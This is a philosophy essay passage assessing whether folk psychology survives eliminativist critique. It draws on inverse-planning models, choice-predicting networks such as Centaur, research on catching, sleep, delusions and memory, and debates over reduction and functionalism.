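*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A second parking space is hidden behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which sometimes comes to the campus but is not there today.

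A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose the student's favourite is equally likely to be any of the three trucks, and he is equally likely to have expected the Lebanese or the Mexican truck behind the building. The probability that he walks round is 0.9 if he expects to find his favourite there and 0.1 otherwise. When he sees the Lebanese truck, the probability that he turns back is 0.9 if he likes Korean food best, 0.1 if Lebanese and 0.5 if Mexican.

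| Favourite | Expected behind the building | Walks round | Turns back | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

All six combinations were equally probable beforehand, so we can compare the numbers in the last column directly. They add up to 0.78. The two rows in which Mexican food is his favourite account for 0.50 of this, so the probability that he likes it best has risen from 33 to 64 per cent. The three rows in which he expected the Mexican truck account for 0.55, so the probability that he expected it has risen from 50 to 71 per cent. An observer can infer a false belief and a desire for something that is nowhere in sight by watching where someone walks.

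In the 2009 experiments, people watched dots move through simple mazes and judged which of three goals each dot was heading for. The best version of the model, which allowed for changes of goal, correlated with their judgements at 0.97 in one experiment and 0.95 in another. But a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, did almost as well, with 0.96 and 0.91. This version of the model assumed that the dots knew everything about the maze, so it tested inferences about goals but not about beliefs.

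The 2017 study tested both. Sixteen people watched a triangle, representing the student, in 73 scenes. The model's correlation with their average judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs from the model, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A rival model that used only cues from the triangle's movement reached 0.62 for desires, but did about as well as the full model for beliefs, at 0.77.

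A second experiment distinguished the two more clearly. People had to work out where three hidden food carts were from the route of someone looking for them. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers, compared with only 0.61 for the movement cues, even though the researchers had fitted the cues to this task separately. However, the researchers had left five scenes out of their analysis of the first experiment because the student in them behaved as no rational student would. A model that assumes rationality can explain little of such behavior, which people often have to make sense of in real life.

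These results are good evidence about how people interpret others. Morton complained that nobody had stated the theory people supposedly use, and inverse planning is an exact statement of a small part of it. Inverse planning also supports Churchland's claim that folk psychology has the structure of a theory, although a simulation theorist could accept inverse planning too, since Baker and colleagues suggest that people may use their own planning abilities in reverse.

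But these results are not evidence that beliefs exist, and neither were people's reactions to Heider and Simmel's moving shapes. The people in these experiments also didn't become better at understanding others. Any progress here is in what scientists know about folk psychology.

### Models learned from data

Researchers can now also train neural networks to predict choices without specifying what kind of theory to use. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) had people choose between the gambles in 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier collection. They then compared networks that had to follow the form of a classic theory with one that could use the information about the gambles in any way.

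One network used the expected-utility formula but learned the shape of u from the data. Another used the form of prospect theory and learned both curves. The table shows the share of new problems in which each model picked the gamble that most people preferred.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned curves | 82.33% |
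| Mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The curves that the networks learned looked much like the ones theorists had drawn by hand. This supports the classic theories, but converting probabilities into decision weights improved predictions by less than one percentage point. The improvement may be small partly because Kahneman and Tversky had picked problems that expected utility theory would predict poorly, while the new collection covered a much wider range. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted better than prospect theory, which supports the complaint about stagnation.

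The unconstrained network did better mainly because the value it gave one gamble could depend on the other. In the classic theories, how much a person wants a prize does not depend on what else is on offer. If it does, people may not have the settled desires that Ramsey set out to measure. Common sense is less committed to that independence, since most people know that a decent salary seems smaller next to a large one.

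Peterson and colleagues then used this discovery to build the mixture in the table. It has two utility curves, only one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two probability curves, only one of which exaggerates small chances. A network sets how much each curve counts for a given pair of gambles. The mixture came within 0.66 percentage points of the unconstrained network, and people can understand its parts. So the classic theories fell short mostly because they didn't specify when to apply their principles, rather than because the principles were wrong.

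Gambles are a narrow test, however, because the experimenters told people the chances, which left little to believe or doubt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained a large language model on them to produce a model called Centaur.

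In all but one of the experiments the researchers compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It gave an average probability of about 64 per cent to what a person actually did, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. (These are geometric averages, calculated from error scores of 0.44 and 0.56.) It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

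The language model did nearly as well as the specialised models even before this training, giving about 56 per cent. It had learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of which describes what people think and want. Centaur is therefore a poor example of a predictor developed independently of folk psychology, whether or not such networks have beliefs of their own.

### Whether better prediction favours elimination

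Lakatos held that a theory is overturned only by a better one, and an eliminativist might hope that one of these networks is that better theory. Critics of Centaur doubt that it is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms that produce people's choices. It could in principle be trained on any kind of behaviour, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that does not could produce the same answers. Treating Centaur as a model of cognition because its answers match people's requires a form of functionalism that Binz and colleagues do not defend.

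These criticisms also count against using Centaur to argue that beliefs don't exist. Churchland expected a true account of what goes on in the brain to replace the concept of belief. A network that predicts choices without such an account doesn't show what produces them, so beliefs and desires still could.

But the same point applies to the formulas that defenders of folk psychology use. The expected-utility formula could predict a woman's choices even if nothing in her head resembled a probability or a utility. This weakens Fodor's argument from folk psychology's success to its truth, particularly now that other methods predict some choices better.

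An explanation goes beyond a prediction by showing what would have happened if something had been different. If someone had told the student that the Mexican truck was not coming, he would probably have gone straight to the Korean one. The inverse-planning model gives this answer because it represents his belief and his desire separately, so one can change the belief without changing the desire. A trained network may give the same answer, but its users would still need to find out what in the network produced it.

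Binz and colleagues did something like this in a case study, in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. The researchers asked another language model to explain the choices, and from its answers they took the rule that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but this rule had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers revised the rule to weigh the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability together, it matched the choices as closely as Centaur did.

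Anyone can state the revised rule in everyday terms: people want the better product, and they believe some experts more than others. As with the gambles, a network without explicit beliefs and desires exposed a fault in the existing theories, and researchers repaired it in a way that fits easily with folk psychology. Elimination would look more attractive if the networks still far outperformed the theories after many such repairs, and if what the networks had learned could not plausibly be described in terms of what people think and want.

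## The phenomena Churchland said folk psychology could not explain

Beliefs and desires are best at explaining behaviour like choosing between two products. Churchland based his charge that folk psychology explains too little on harder cases, including sleep, mental illness, memory and catching a fly ball. Scientists know far more about these than they did in 1981, so we can now ask whether their explanations use beliefs and desires at all.

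### Whether a theory must explain everything on a list

Horgan and Woodward objected to the list itself, arguing that nobody can say in advance what a theory ought to explain, because it takes a good deal of knowledge to tell which phenomena belong together. The chemists who criticised Lavoisier for ignoring the shininess of metals had grouped the wrong things together. People who studied light made a similar mistake when they expected a theory of optics to explain facts that depend on the eye and the brain, and Horgan and Woodward thought this slowed progress in optics. They likewise saw no reason to expect a theory of common human actions to explain sleep or complicated muscular coordination.

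The objection is sound, but a defender could easily abuse it by defining folk psychology's domain as whatever it explains well, so that it could never fail. Lavoisier could be excused for saying nothing about why metals are shiny because his theory did so well with compounds, and because physicists later explained the shininess by the electrons that move freely through a metal. A defender of folk psychology therefore must define its domain before looking at the results. "Common human actions" is a fairly clear definition. It excludes sleep but seems to include running for a ball, since a fielder does that on purpose.

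Horgan and Woodward also complained that Churchland had ignored psychologists' own theories of perception, memory and learning, many of which use concepts much like belief and judgement. If one of those theories best explains something on his list, the failure of common sense to explain it is not a failure of the concept of belief.

### Catching a fly ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a fielder could judge a ball hit straight towards her from the angle of her gaze. Let h be the ball's height above her eyes and d its horizontal distance from her. The steepness of her gaze, which is the tangent of its angle, is h/d. Suppose the ball starts 40 metres away and stays up for four seconds. If we ignore air resistance and round the acceleration of gravity to 10 metres per second squared, its height after t seconds is 20t − 5t². If it is going to come down exactly where she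 stands, its distance is 40 − 10t, and so

h/d = 5t(4 − t) / 10(4 − t) = t/2

The steepness rises at a constant rate. If the ball is going to drop short, the rise slows down, and if it is going over her head, the rise speeds up:

| Seconds in the air | Lands 4 m in front of her | Comes straight to her | Lands 4 m behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
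| 3 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

A fielder can therefore run forwards when the rise slows and backwards when it speeds up. If she keeps the rise steady, she will meet the ball without working out where it will land. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. One rival theory is that fielders run so that the ball's image seems to travel in a straight line. Another is that they unconsciously calculate the ball's flight and predict where it will land.

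All three theories predict much the same running path for an ordinary ball. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore tested them with virtual balls that flew in physically impossible ways (Brown University, 2010). Twelve varsity baseball and softball players wore headsets and chased the balls around a room 40 feet square. Their movements fitted the theory of optical acceleration cancellation. Warren concluded that fielders don't need "a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

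A later experiment has reopened the question. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, proposed that people combine what they see with what they know about gravity and the size of the ball. At the start of the flight, the time T until the ball comes back to eye level is

T = 2sω / gθ

Here s is the ball's true diameter, θ the angle it takes up in the fielder's view, ω the speed at which her gaze has to rise, and g the acceleration of gravity. Dividing s by θ gives the ball's distance. Multiplying that distance by ω gives its upward speed, and the time it takes to go up and come down is twice that speed divided by g.

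If people use g, changing gravity should cause them to make particular errors. Aguado and López-Moliner made virtual gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker than normal and analysed the movements of eleven people. Stronger gravity made people running forward take more curved paths, as the predictive theory implied. The researchers could not get a model based on optical cancellation to reproduce this pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. The best-fitting model assumed that people gave a weight of about 19 per cent to the Earth's normal gravity and 81 per cent to the gravity they were seeing.

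The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because under normal gravity the predictive model and the cancellation strategy are almost indistinguishable. The newer experiment was also rather unlike baseball. The balls landed only three metres from where people started and vanished for the last tenth of the flight, and people could not find out whether they had judged correctly.

None of this mentions what the fielder believes or wants, but a third approach does, at least in name. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a fielder who has "beliefs" about where the ball is and chooses movements to minimise the sum of her final distance from the ball, her uncertainty and the energy she spends. When this simulated fielder had enough time to watch the ball, she ran just as the cancellation strategy and its main rivals among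 simple rules prescribe, although, as *Computational elements of natural vision* points out, the model does not represent any of the angles in those rules. When the ball was too fast for her to reach by running backwards or sideways, she turned away from it and sprinted. Willie Mays did this before his famous catch in the 1954 World Series, and the simple rules cannot explain it.

These beliefs and costs are related to Ramsey's probabilities and utilities, so one could call the model a distant descendant of folk psychology. But its beliefs are probability distributions over positions and speeds, which the simulated fielder revises many times during one catch and which no real fielder could put into words. The model also describes a good solution to the fielder's problem without showing that a real fielder's brain uses such beliefs to reach it. If a simple rule produces the same run, she may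 be following only that rule.

Fielders' beliefs about how they catch are mostly wrong. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and this student got the details wrong. Some said "experience". The others said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight. They cannot have done so, because fielders start running the right way before the ball gets there. In another experiment, people caught a ball and immediately afterwards chose a description of how their gaze had moved. Some confidently chose gaze movements that would have made them miss the ball.

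Churchland was therefore right that beliefs and desires do not explain how people catch. They still explain why a fielder runs for the ball, and why she stops if she hears a teammate call for it. They may also help explain whether she tries. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that optical acceleration cancellation does not account for people's judgements about whether they can reach a ball.

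### Sleep

Common sense includes little about sleep beyond the observation that people sleep because they are tired and usually feel better afterwards. People have occasionally noticed more. In the first century AD, the Roman teacher Quintilian remarked that letting a night pass makes a memory much stronger, but admitted that he did not know why.

Many researchers now think that the sleeping brain strengthens new memories by reactivating them. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, tended to fire together while a rat slept if they had fired together while it explored. In 2007 Björn Rasch and colleagues tested whether such reactivation helps people remember. Volunteers learned the positions of pairs of cards in a room that smelled of roses. When the researchers released the same smell during deep sleep, the volunteers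 remembered about 97 per cent of what they had known the evening before, compared with 86 per cent on a night without it. Later studies usually found smaller benefits. In 2020 Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues combined the results of 91 experiments that used smells or sounds and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations.

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli think instead that the brain weakens most of the connections between its cells during sleep. On their theory, learning strengthens these connections all day, which uses energy and would eventually leave no room for more learning. In 2017 their group measured 6,920 connections in the brains of mice and found that the area of contact was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after waking. But in 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues trained mice to balance on a rotating rod and found that those allowed to sleep afterwards grew more new connections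 than those kept awake. A 2024 study of zebrafish larvae found that cells lost connections mainly when the need for sleep was high, so sleep by itself may not be enough to cause the loss.

The most publicised theory of sleep is that it cleans the brain. According to *Sleep Patterns and Human Brain Health*, brain cells produce waste while a person is awake, and removing it takes about the same effort however much there is, so it is more efficient to let the waste build up and clear it all at once. In 2013 a team at the University of Rochester reported that sleeping mice cleared amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, twice as fast as waking mice. A likely reason, according to *Sleep as the Foundation of Brain Health*, is that the space between brain cells grows by 60 per cent during sleep and lets more fluid through.

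*Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite, that sleeping mice cleared less of a dye from their brains than awake mice did. *Sleeping mice cleared amyloid twice as fast as awake ones* (Brown, 2026) puts the reduction at about a quarter, although a press release from the 2024 team's university, Imperial College London, said about 30 per cent. Defenders of the cleaning theory replied that injecting dye into brain tissue can injure it and disturb the flow the experimenters want to measure.

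Researchers had not settled the matter by the autumn of 2026, when *Brain Drain* (Couch, 2026) described their disagreement about how fluid leaves the brain. The review *Glymphatic Dysfunction Across Neurological Disorders* sides with the Rochester team. It cites a study in which mice bred to develop amyloid deposits accumulated more of them, and remembered less, when researchers kept interrupting their sleep. But if waking brains produce more waste, mice that are kept awake will accumulate more of it even if sleep does nothing to speed its removal, which weakens this evidence. The Picower Institute's *Waves that clear waste from the brain during sleep are impaired* reports that these waves of fluid are impaired in older adults. Researchers hope to find out whether increasing the flow would improve brain health.

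None of these theories uses belief or desire. If the cleaning theory is right, sleep is partly waste disposal, like the work of the kidneys, which nobody expects folk psychology to explain. Horgan and Woodward's objection is therefore very strong here. It is weaker for the strengthening of memories, because how people keep what they have learned is a question about the mind, and common sense made no progress on it after Quintilian.

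### Delusions

Beliefs are more important in some mental illnesses than in others. Delusions are the best test of folk psychology because psychiatrists define them as beliefs held firmly despite strong contrary evidence. A man with a persecutory delusion may be certain that his neighbours are plotting to kill him. Folk psychology can explain why he buys extra locks, but it has much more trouble explaining why he believes in the plot.

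Many researchers trace such beliefs to a fault in how people learn from surprises. In a simple model of learning, a person's expectation V changes in proportion to the prediction error, which is the difference between what happens, x, and what she expected:

new V = V + α(x − V)

The number α sets how fast she learns. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a stranger's glance has something to do with him. A stranger glances at him, and his brain wrongly signals a large error, as if the glance had clearly been meant for him (x = 1). If α is 0.3, his expectation rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. After two more such glances it reaches 0.69. He now has a strong feeling that people are watching him, which a plot would explain.

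In 2007 Philip Corlett and colleagues looked for the fault by scanning the brains of 12 people with delusions and 12 healthy people as they learned which foods gave an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. In healthy people, part of the frontal cortex responded differently when a food had an unexpected result. This difference was abnormal in the group with delusions, and the more abnormal it was, the more prone people were to delusions. The theory also fits what doctors know about treatment, because drugs for psychosis block dopamine, a chemical messenger released by cells that signal prediction errors.

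The study was small, with only twenty-four people, and the theory has a more basic problem. A person who learns too readily from errors should also give up his delusion readily when the neighbours turn out to be friendly. Researchers have therefore suggested further faults that make established beliefs unusually rigid. Lakatos would have asked whether these additions predict anything new or only protect the theory from contrary evidence.

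In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist and patient discuss the evidence for a delusional belief, think of other explanations and test them. The man who fears his neighbours might leave the house without his usual precautions and see whether anyone attacks him. In 2020 David Turner and colleagues combined 35 trials and found that the therapy reduced delusions by 0.37 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. Antipsychotic drugs reduce symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by about 0.45 standard deviations more than a placebo does, though most people in the therapy trials were also taking drugs.

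The average for therapy may be too high. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues found in 2014 that its effect on delusions and hallucinations was 0.57 standard deviations when the assessors knew who had received it, but 0.08 when they did not. The best evidence that some forms of the therapy work comes from a 2021 trial by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, in which the assessors did not know who had received which treatment. They gave 130 people with long-standing persecutory delusions either a new programme designed to help them learn that they were safe, or the same amount of friendly conversation. The programme reduced how strongly people believed their delusions by about 11 percentage points more than conversation did, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. This was one trial by the team that developed the programme, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

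Friendly company cannot explain the difference, since both groups had it. But therapists also brought patients into situations they feared, and a sceptic about belief could say that the fear faded through repeated exposure and the talk about plots faded with it. An earlier trial by Freeman's group, published in 2015, is harder to describe without mental states. In that trial, 77 patients had just their usual care, while another 73 also had therapy that dealt only with their worrying and did not dispute their delusions. The therapy group's delusions became less severe than the other group's, and the reduction in worry accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

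Other discoveries about mental illness did not depend on folk psychology. In 2007 Josep Dalmau and colleagues described women whose psychosis and seizures came from antibodies that attacked receptors in their brains. Beliefs do not explain how these women became ill. Such patients often recover when doctors suppress the immune system.

The evidence from delusions is mixed. The theory of prediction errors explains where a delusion comes from, which people had no good explanation for before. The expectations in the theory resemble beliefs that come in degrees, but a patient need not be aware of them or agree with them. Once the delusion exists, the ordinary concept of belief is still useful for describing it, predicting what the patient will do and, to a modest extent, weakening it.

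### Memory

Churchland marvelled at how fast memory finds what is relevant. The best-known discovery about memory is that people have several kinds of it, which he did not mention. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom scientists knew as H.M., and removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison remained intelligent and could hold a conversation, but he forgot new events within minutes.

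The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is difficult at first because every movement looks reversed. He made ten attempts a day for three days, and by the end he made far fewer errors. He retained the skill between days, starting each day about as well as he had finished the day before, but he never remembered having practised it.

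One patient's case could not show that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, because a skill might be easier to retain than a fact. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues compared two groups of patients who were learning to predict sunshine or rain from patterned cards. Patients with amnesia improved at a normal rate but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages a different part of the brain, remembered the session well but failed to improve. So the difference can't be explained by one kind of memory being easier to retain than the other.

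Neuroscientists can now also interfere with the cells that store a particular memory. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory marked the cells that were active in a mouse's hippocampus while it explored a harmless box. The next day they put the mouse in a different box, used light to reactivate the marked cells, and gave it a mild electric shock to the feet. When they returned the mouse to the first box, it froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there. Control mice did not react this way. The researchers called this a false memory, a term from folk psychology. But they produced it by reactivating chosen cells, and a simple association between the box and the shock would explain the freezing as well as a belief would.

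Research on retrieval comes closer to what Churchland asked about. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues bred mice that lacked a certain receptor in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. These mice learned to use four landmarks to swim to a hidden platform, and could find it again as well as normal mice. When the researchers removed three of the landmarks, normal mice still found the platform, but the altered mice did much worse. CA3 seems to help rebuild a whole memory from a fragment of it. This explains how the smell of a kitchen can bring back a childhood holiday. How people recall relevant memories is still largely unexplained, though. The CA3 finding doesn't explain, for example, how a doctor who sees a puzzling rash immediately thinks of a lecture she heard ten years ago, when the two have nothing obvious in common.

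Memory researchers have kept part of the everyday concept of memory and divided the rest. People normally believe what they hold in declarative memory, while skills, habits and conditioned fears depend largely on other systems. Ordinary speakers already distinguished knowing how to ride a bicycle from knowing that Paris is in France, but they had no reason to expect that an operation could remove the ability to learn facts and leave the ability to learn skills. Folk psychology needed correcting, but the correction did not require anyone to deny that people have beliefs.

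### A false theory or a narrow one?

| Phenomenon | Best current account | Does it use anything like belief or desire? | Verdict on folk psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a fly ball | Constant adjustment to how the ball appears to move, possibly with prediction | Only in some models, and only distantly | Explains why the fielder runs, but not how she gets there |
| Sleep | Strengthening of memories and adjustment of connections; waste removal is in dispute | No | Mostly outside its domain |
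| Delusions | Faulty learning from unexpected events | Partly | Explains what patients do, but not how delusions begin |
| Memory | Several systems in different parts of the brain | Partly, for facts and events | Needs revision |

Churchland was right that failures like these show folk psychology to be superficial at best. In all four cases, nearly everything people have learned since 1981 about how the process works came from experiments, and very little came from common sense. His further suspicion, that folk psychology is false, has much less support.

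A better explanation shows that a theory is false only if it contradicts part of the theory. The explanation of catching contradicts what fielders say about how they judge the ball, but their mistake is about vision, and no principle about belief and desire implies it. Discoveries about sleep contradict nothing in folk psychology. Only the work on memory corrects an assumption that ordinary people might well have made about the mind, and it does not contradict Churchland's law of action.

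The successful explanations also have little in common with one another. One concerns angles of gaze, another the size of connections between cells, and another the way people learn from errors. Churchland thought a single theory should explain all these phenomena because they are all mental. But if scientists need several theories to explain them, it is not surprising that folk psychology could not do so alone. His list may have grouped the wrong things together, as Lavoisier's critics did.

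However, a narrow theory still has to succeed within its domain, and the fact that folk psychology doesn't explain sleep is no evidence that it is right about action. Lavoisier could reasonably ignore the shininess of metals because he weighed what went into his reactions and what came out, and the weights matched. The closest evidence folk psychology has comes from experiments that strengthened people's intentions and changed their behaviour, but the effects were modest.

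It may also be hard to reserve ordinary beliefs for folk psychology. The model of learning from errors is meant to explain how people form expectations in general, with delusions as the case where the process goes wrong. If it succeeds with delusions, researchers will apply it to the states folk psychology is supposed to explain best, such as a woman's belief that her train will be on time. Whether they explained beliefs or replaced them would depend on how closely what they found in the brain resembled a belief.

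## Whether belief and desire match anything in the brain

Churchland suspected that folk psychology's worst fault was its isolation from the natural sciences. This charge is the hardest of the three to assess, because philosophers disagree about how closely belief and desire would have to match something in the brain.

### What a reduction would require

The closest match would be a reduction of folk psychology to a theory of the brain. Horgan and Woodward quote a 1979 book in which Paul Churchland describes an ideal reduction. In such a reduction, bridge laws pair each term of the old theory with an expression of the new one that applies in the same cases. Scientists use these laws to translate the old theory's central principles, and the translations are theorems of the new theory.

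Physicists achieved this with the classical gas law, T = PV/μR. Molecular theory implies that the pressure and volume of a gas depend on the total energy E with which its molecules move about:

PV = (2/3)E

The bridge law pairs temperature with this energy:

E = (3/2)μRT

Substituting for E gives PV = μRT, which is the gas law. Temperature survived, and physicists now know what it is.

To reduce folk psychology in the same way, neuroscientists would have to find a kind of brain state for each attitude. Take Churchland's law that whoever fears p desires that p not be the case. Write N₁ for the kind of brain state that goes with fearing and N₂ for the kind that goes with desiring. The bridge laws would be

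F(x, p) ↔ N₁(x, p)

D(x, p) ↔ N₂(x, p)

and neuroscientists would then have to show, without mentioning fear or desire, that

N₁(x, p) → N₂(x, ¬p)

As Fodor (1974) explained in *Special Sciences*, every term in the laws of the reduced science needs a bridge law of this kind. His theory of a language of thought would make these laws easier to find. It holds that someone who believes that Clinton is a Democrat has an inner sentence with that meaning, which her brain handles in the way characteristic of belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that explanations by inner sentences would have the same form as everyday explanations, so the theory offers the prospect of a reduction, although nobody has found such sentences in the brain.

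Churchland takes the lack of a reduction seriously because he considers coherence with everything else we know "perhaps the final measure of any hypothesis". He compares folk psychology to Aristotle's cosmology as mechanics developed, and to the idea of a vital spirit as organic chemistry developed. In both cases the old terms matched nothing in the new science, and people eventually gave them up.

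There is also a logical reason to connect the two failures. Gligorov (2025), in *Eliminativism Redux*, notes that a false theory cannot reduce to a true one. In a reduction, the old theory follows from the new theory and the bridge laws, so if the old theory is false, the new theory or a bridge law must be false too. If folk psychology is radically false, we should therefore expect no reduction. But functionalists and dualists also expect none, so the failure by itself counts only against identity theorists, who predicted a smooth reduction.

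### Matching events without matching kinds

Horgan and Woodward agree that a reduction is unlikely. Folk psychology is at least twenty-five centuries old, so nobody designed it to fit modern science term by term. They deny that this makes it false, and they rely on Davidson's anomalous monism to show why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, this is the view that every mental event with causes or effects is identical to some physical event, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with anything else. Davidson's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

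1. Mental events cause physical ones. A woman's wish to stay dry makes her open an umbrella.
2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events under some description.
3. No strict law mentions wishes, beliefs or any other kind of mental event.
4. So the law that covers her wish must describe it in physical terms, and the wish must be a physical event.

Fodor's best-known example, money, makes the idea less strange. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with shells, banknotes and cheques. No useful physical description covers all payments and nothing else, but nobody concludes from this that payments do not exist.

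Horgan and Woodward call Churchland's argument fallacious because he moves from "probably not reducible" to "probably false" without mentioning Davidson's alternative. They are right that the conclusion does not follow. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* similarly argues that classical genetics should not be eliminated just because it has not been reduced to molecular genetics.

However, anomalous monism shows only that beliefs *could* exist without a reduction. A priest could equally say that each case of demonic possession is a brain event, though no law links possession in general to anything neurologists recognise. Geneticists had better grounds for believing in genes, because they could predict the proportions of tall and short pea plants in the next generation long before anyone knew what genes were made of. Defenders of belief need similar predictive successes, and the evidence from behaviour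 provides some modest ones.

Jaegwon Kim and others raised a further difficulty for Davidson. If the covering law mentions only physical properties, it seems to make no difference to the woman's behaviour that the event in her brain is also a wish. This matters to Horgan and Woodward, who want beliefs and desires to explain actions by causing them.

### Functionalism and the alchemist

Functionalists can explain why psychological kinds fail to match physical ones, since they think states made of different materials can all be beliefs. Horgan and Woodward imagine Martians whose chemistry has nothing interesting in common with ours. Folk psychology could be just as true of them, so no physical description would cover both their beliefs and ours.

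Churchland calls functionalism "short-sighted and reactionary" and answers it with a story about alchemy. One version of alchemy held that four spirits, named mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, gave matter its properties. Mercury, for example, made metals shiny and able to melt. Nothing in the chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton corresponded to these spirits, and chemists dropped them.

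Churchland imagines an alchemist who defends the existence of alchemical spirits by becoming a functionalist. The alchemist now says that being "ensouled by mercury" is just being disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated and to unite with other matter in the same state. Since many different substances can have these dispositions, he concludes that alchemy describes a level of organisation that chemists are bound to miss because they focus on atoms. He can even say that he knows how to make gold, if "gold" means anything that behaves enough like it.

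The parody works against anyone who thinks folk psychology is safe because it is abstract. As Churchland says, such a person assumes that beliefs and desires are what all thinking systems have in common, which is the point in dispute.

It does not show that belief is like the spirit of mercury. An abstract theory still makes claims, and the alchemist's claims are false even at their own level of abstraction. Polished brass can look like gold, for example, but nitric acid dissolves brass and leaves gold untouched. If the properties that are supposed to define a spirit do not reliably occur together, nothing plays the role the theory describes. Other abstract categories pass this test. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately and have different structures, yet biologists can say a good deal about what both kinds of eye do for the animal.

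A functionalist should therefore ask whether the supposed effects of a belief occur together. If a woman learns that her early train now leaves an hour later, we would expect her to change all the plans she based on the old time. People usually do this, and alchemists had no comparable evidence for their theories. But mental states are tied to action more loosely than Churchland's laws suggest, because people often fail to do what they intend.

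*Contrary Views*, a review of a book about the Churchlands, calls the comparison between folk psychology and alchemy "spot on" for another reason: both are loose collections of half-understood and mutually inconsistent beliefs and practices. If so, there is less reason to expect folk psychology to prove right or wrong as a whole, and scientists could keep the parts that work.

### Belief without language

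Churchland has a more specific reason to expect that neuroscientists will find nothing like beliefs, which is that people have modelled thought on speech. His argument is roughly this:

1. Folk psychology describes thinking as the handling of states that are structured like sentences.
2. Infants and other animals learn a great deal without language, and our ancestors' brains did so long before anyone spoke.
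3. Speech is only one of many skills that this older machinery makes possible.
4. So the brain's basic states are probably not structured like sentences, even in adults who speak.

Churchland illustrates the argument with a story about the future. Neuroscientists discover that the brain could handle a far richer kind of language, and they construct one. Its strings of symbols, which he calls *Übersatzen*, are neither true nor false and do not imply one another. Within two generations everyone uses them, and people explain one another by "übersatzenal attitudes" instead of beliefs. He argues that people model the mind on whatever system they communicate with, so a different system would have given them a different folk psychology.

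The step from the second premise to the conclusion would fail if infants and animals had Fodor's inner language. Patricia Churchland argues against this idea using research on rats. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory described grid cells in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

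Patricia Churchland told Mölder that place cells also fire while a resting rat mentally retraces a route. She takes this as evidence that rats have map-like knowledge, which she thinks is almost certainly more fundamental than propositional knowledge.

Maps store information differently from lists of sentences. Ten landmarks have 45 distances between them, one for each pair. If someone moves one landmark, an animal that stored each distance as a separate sentence would have to correct nine sentences, while an animal with a map would only have to move one point.

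How far this damages folk psychology depends on whether ordinary people take beliefs to be sentences. They say that a dog thinks its dinner is in the kitchen, but few imagine a sentence in the dog's head. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that the simplest sort of belief is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer".

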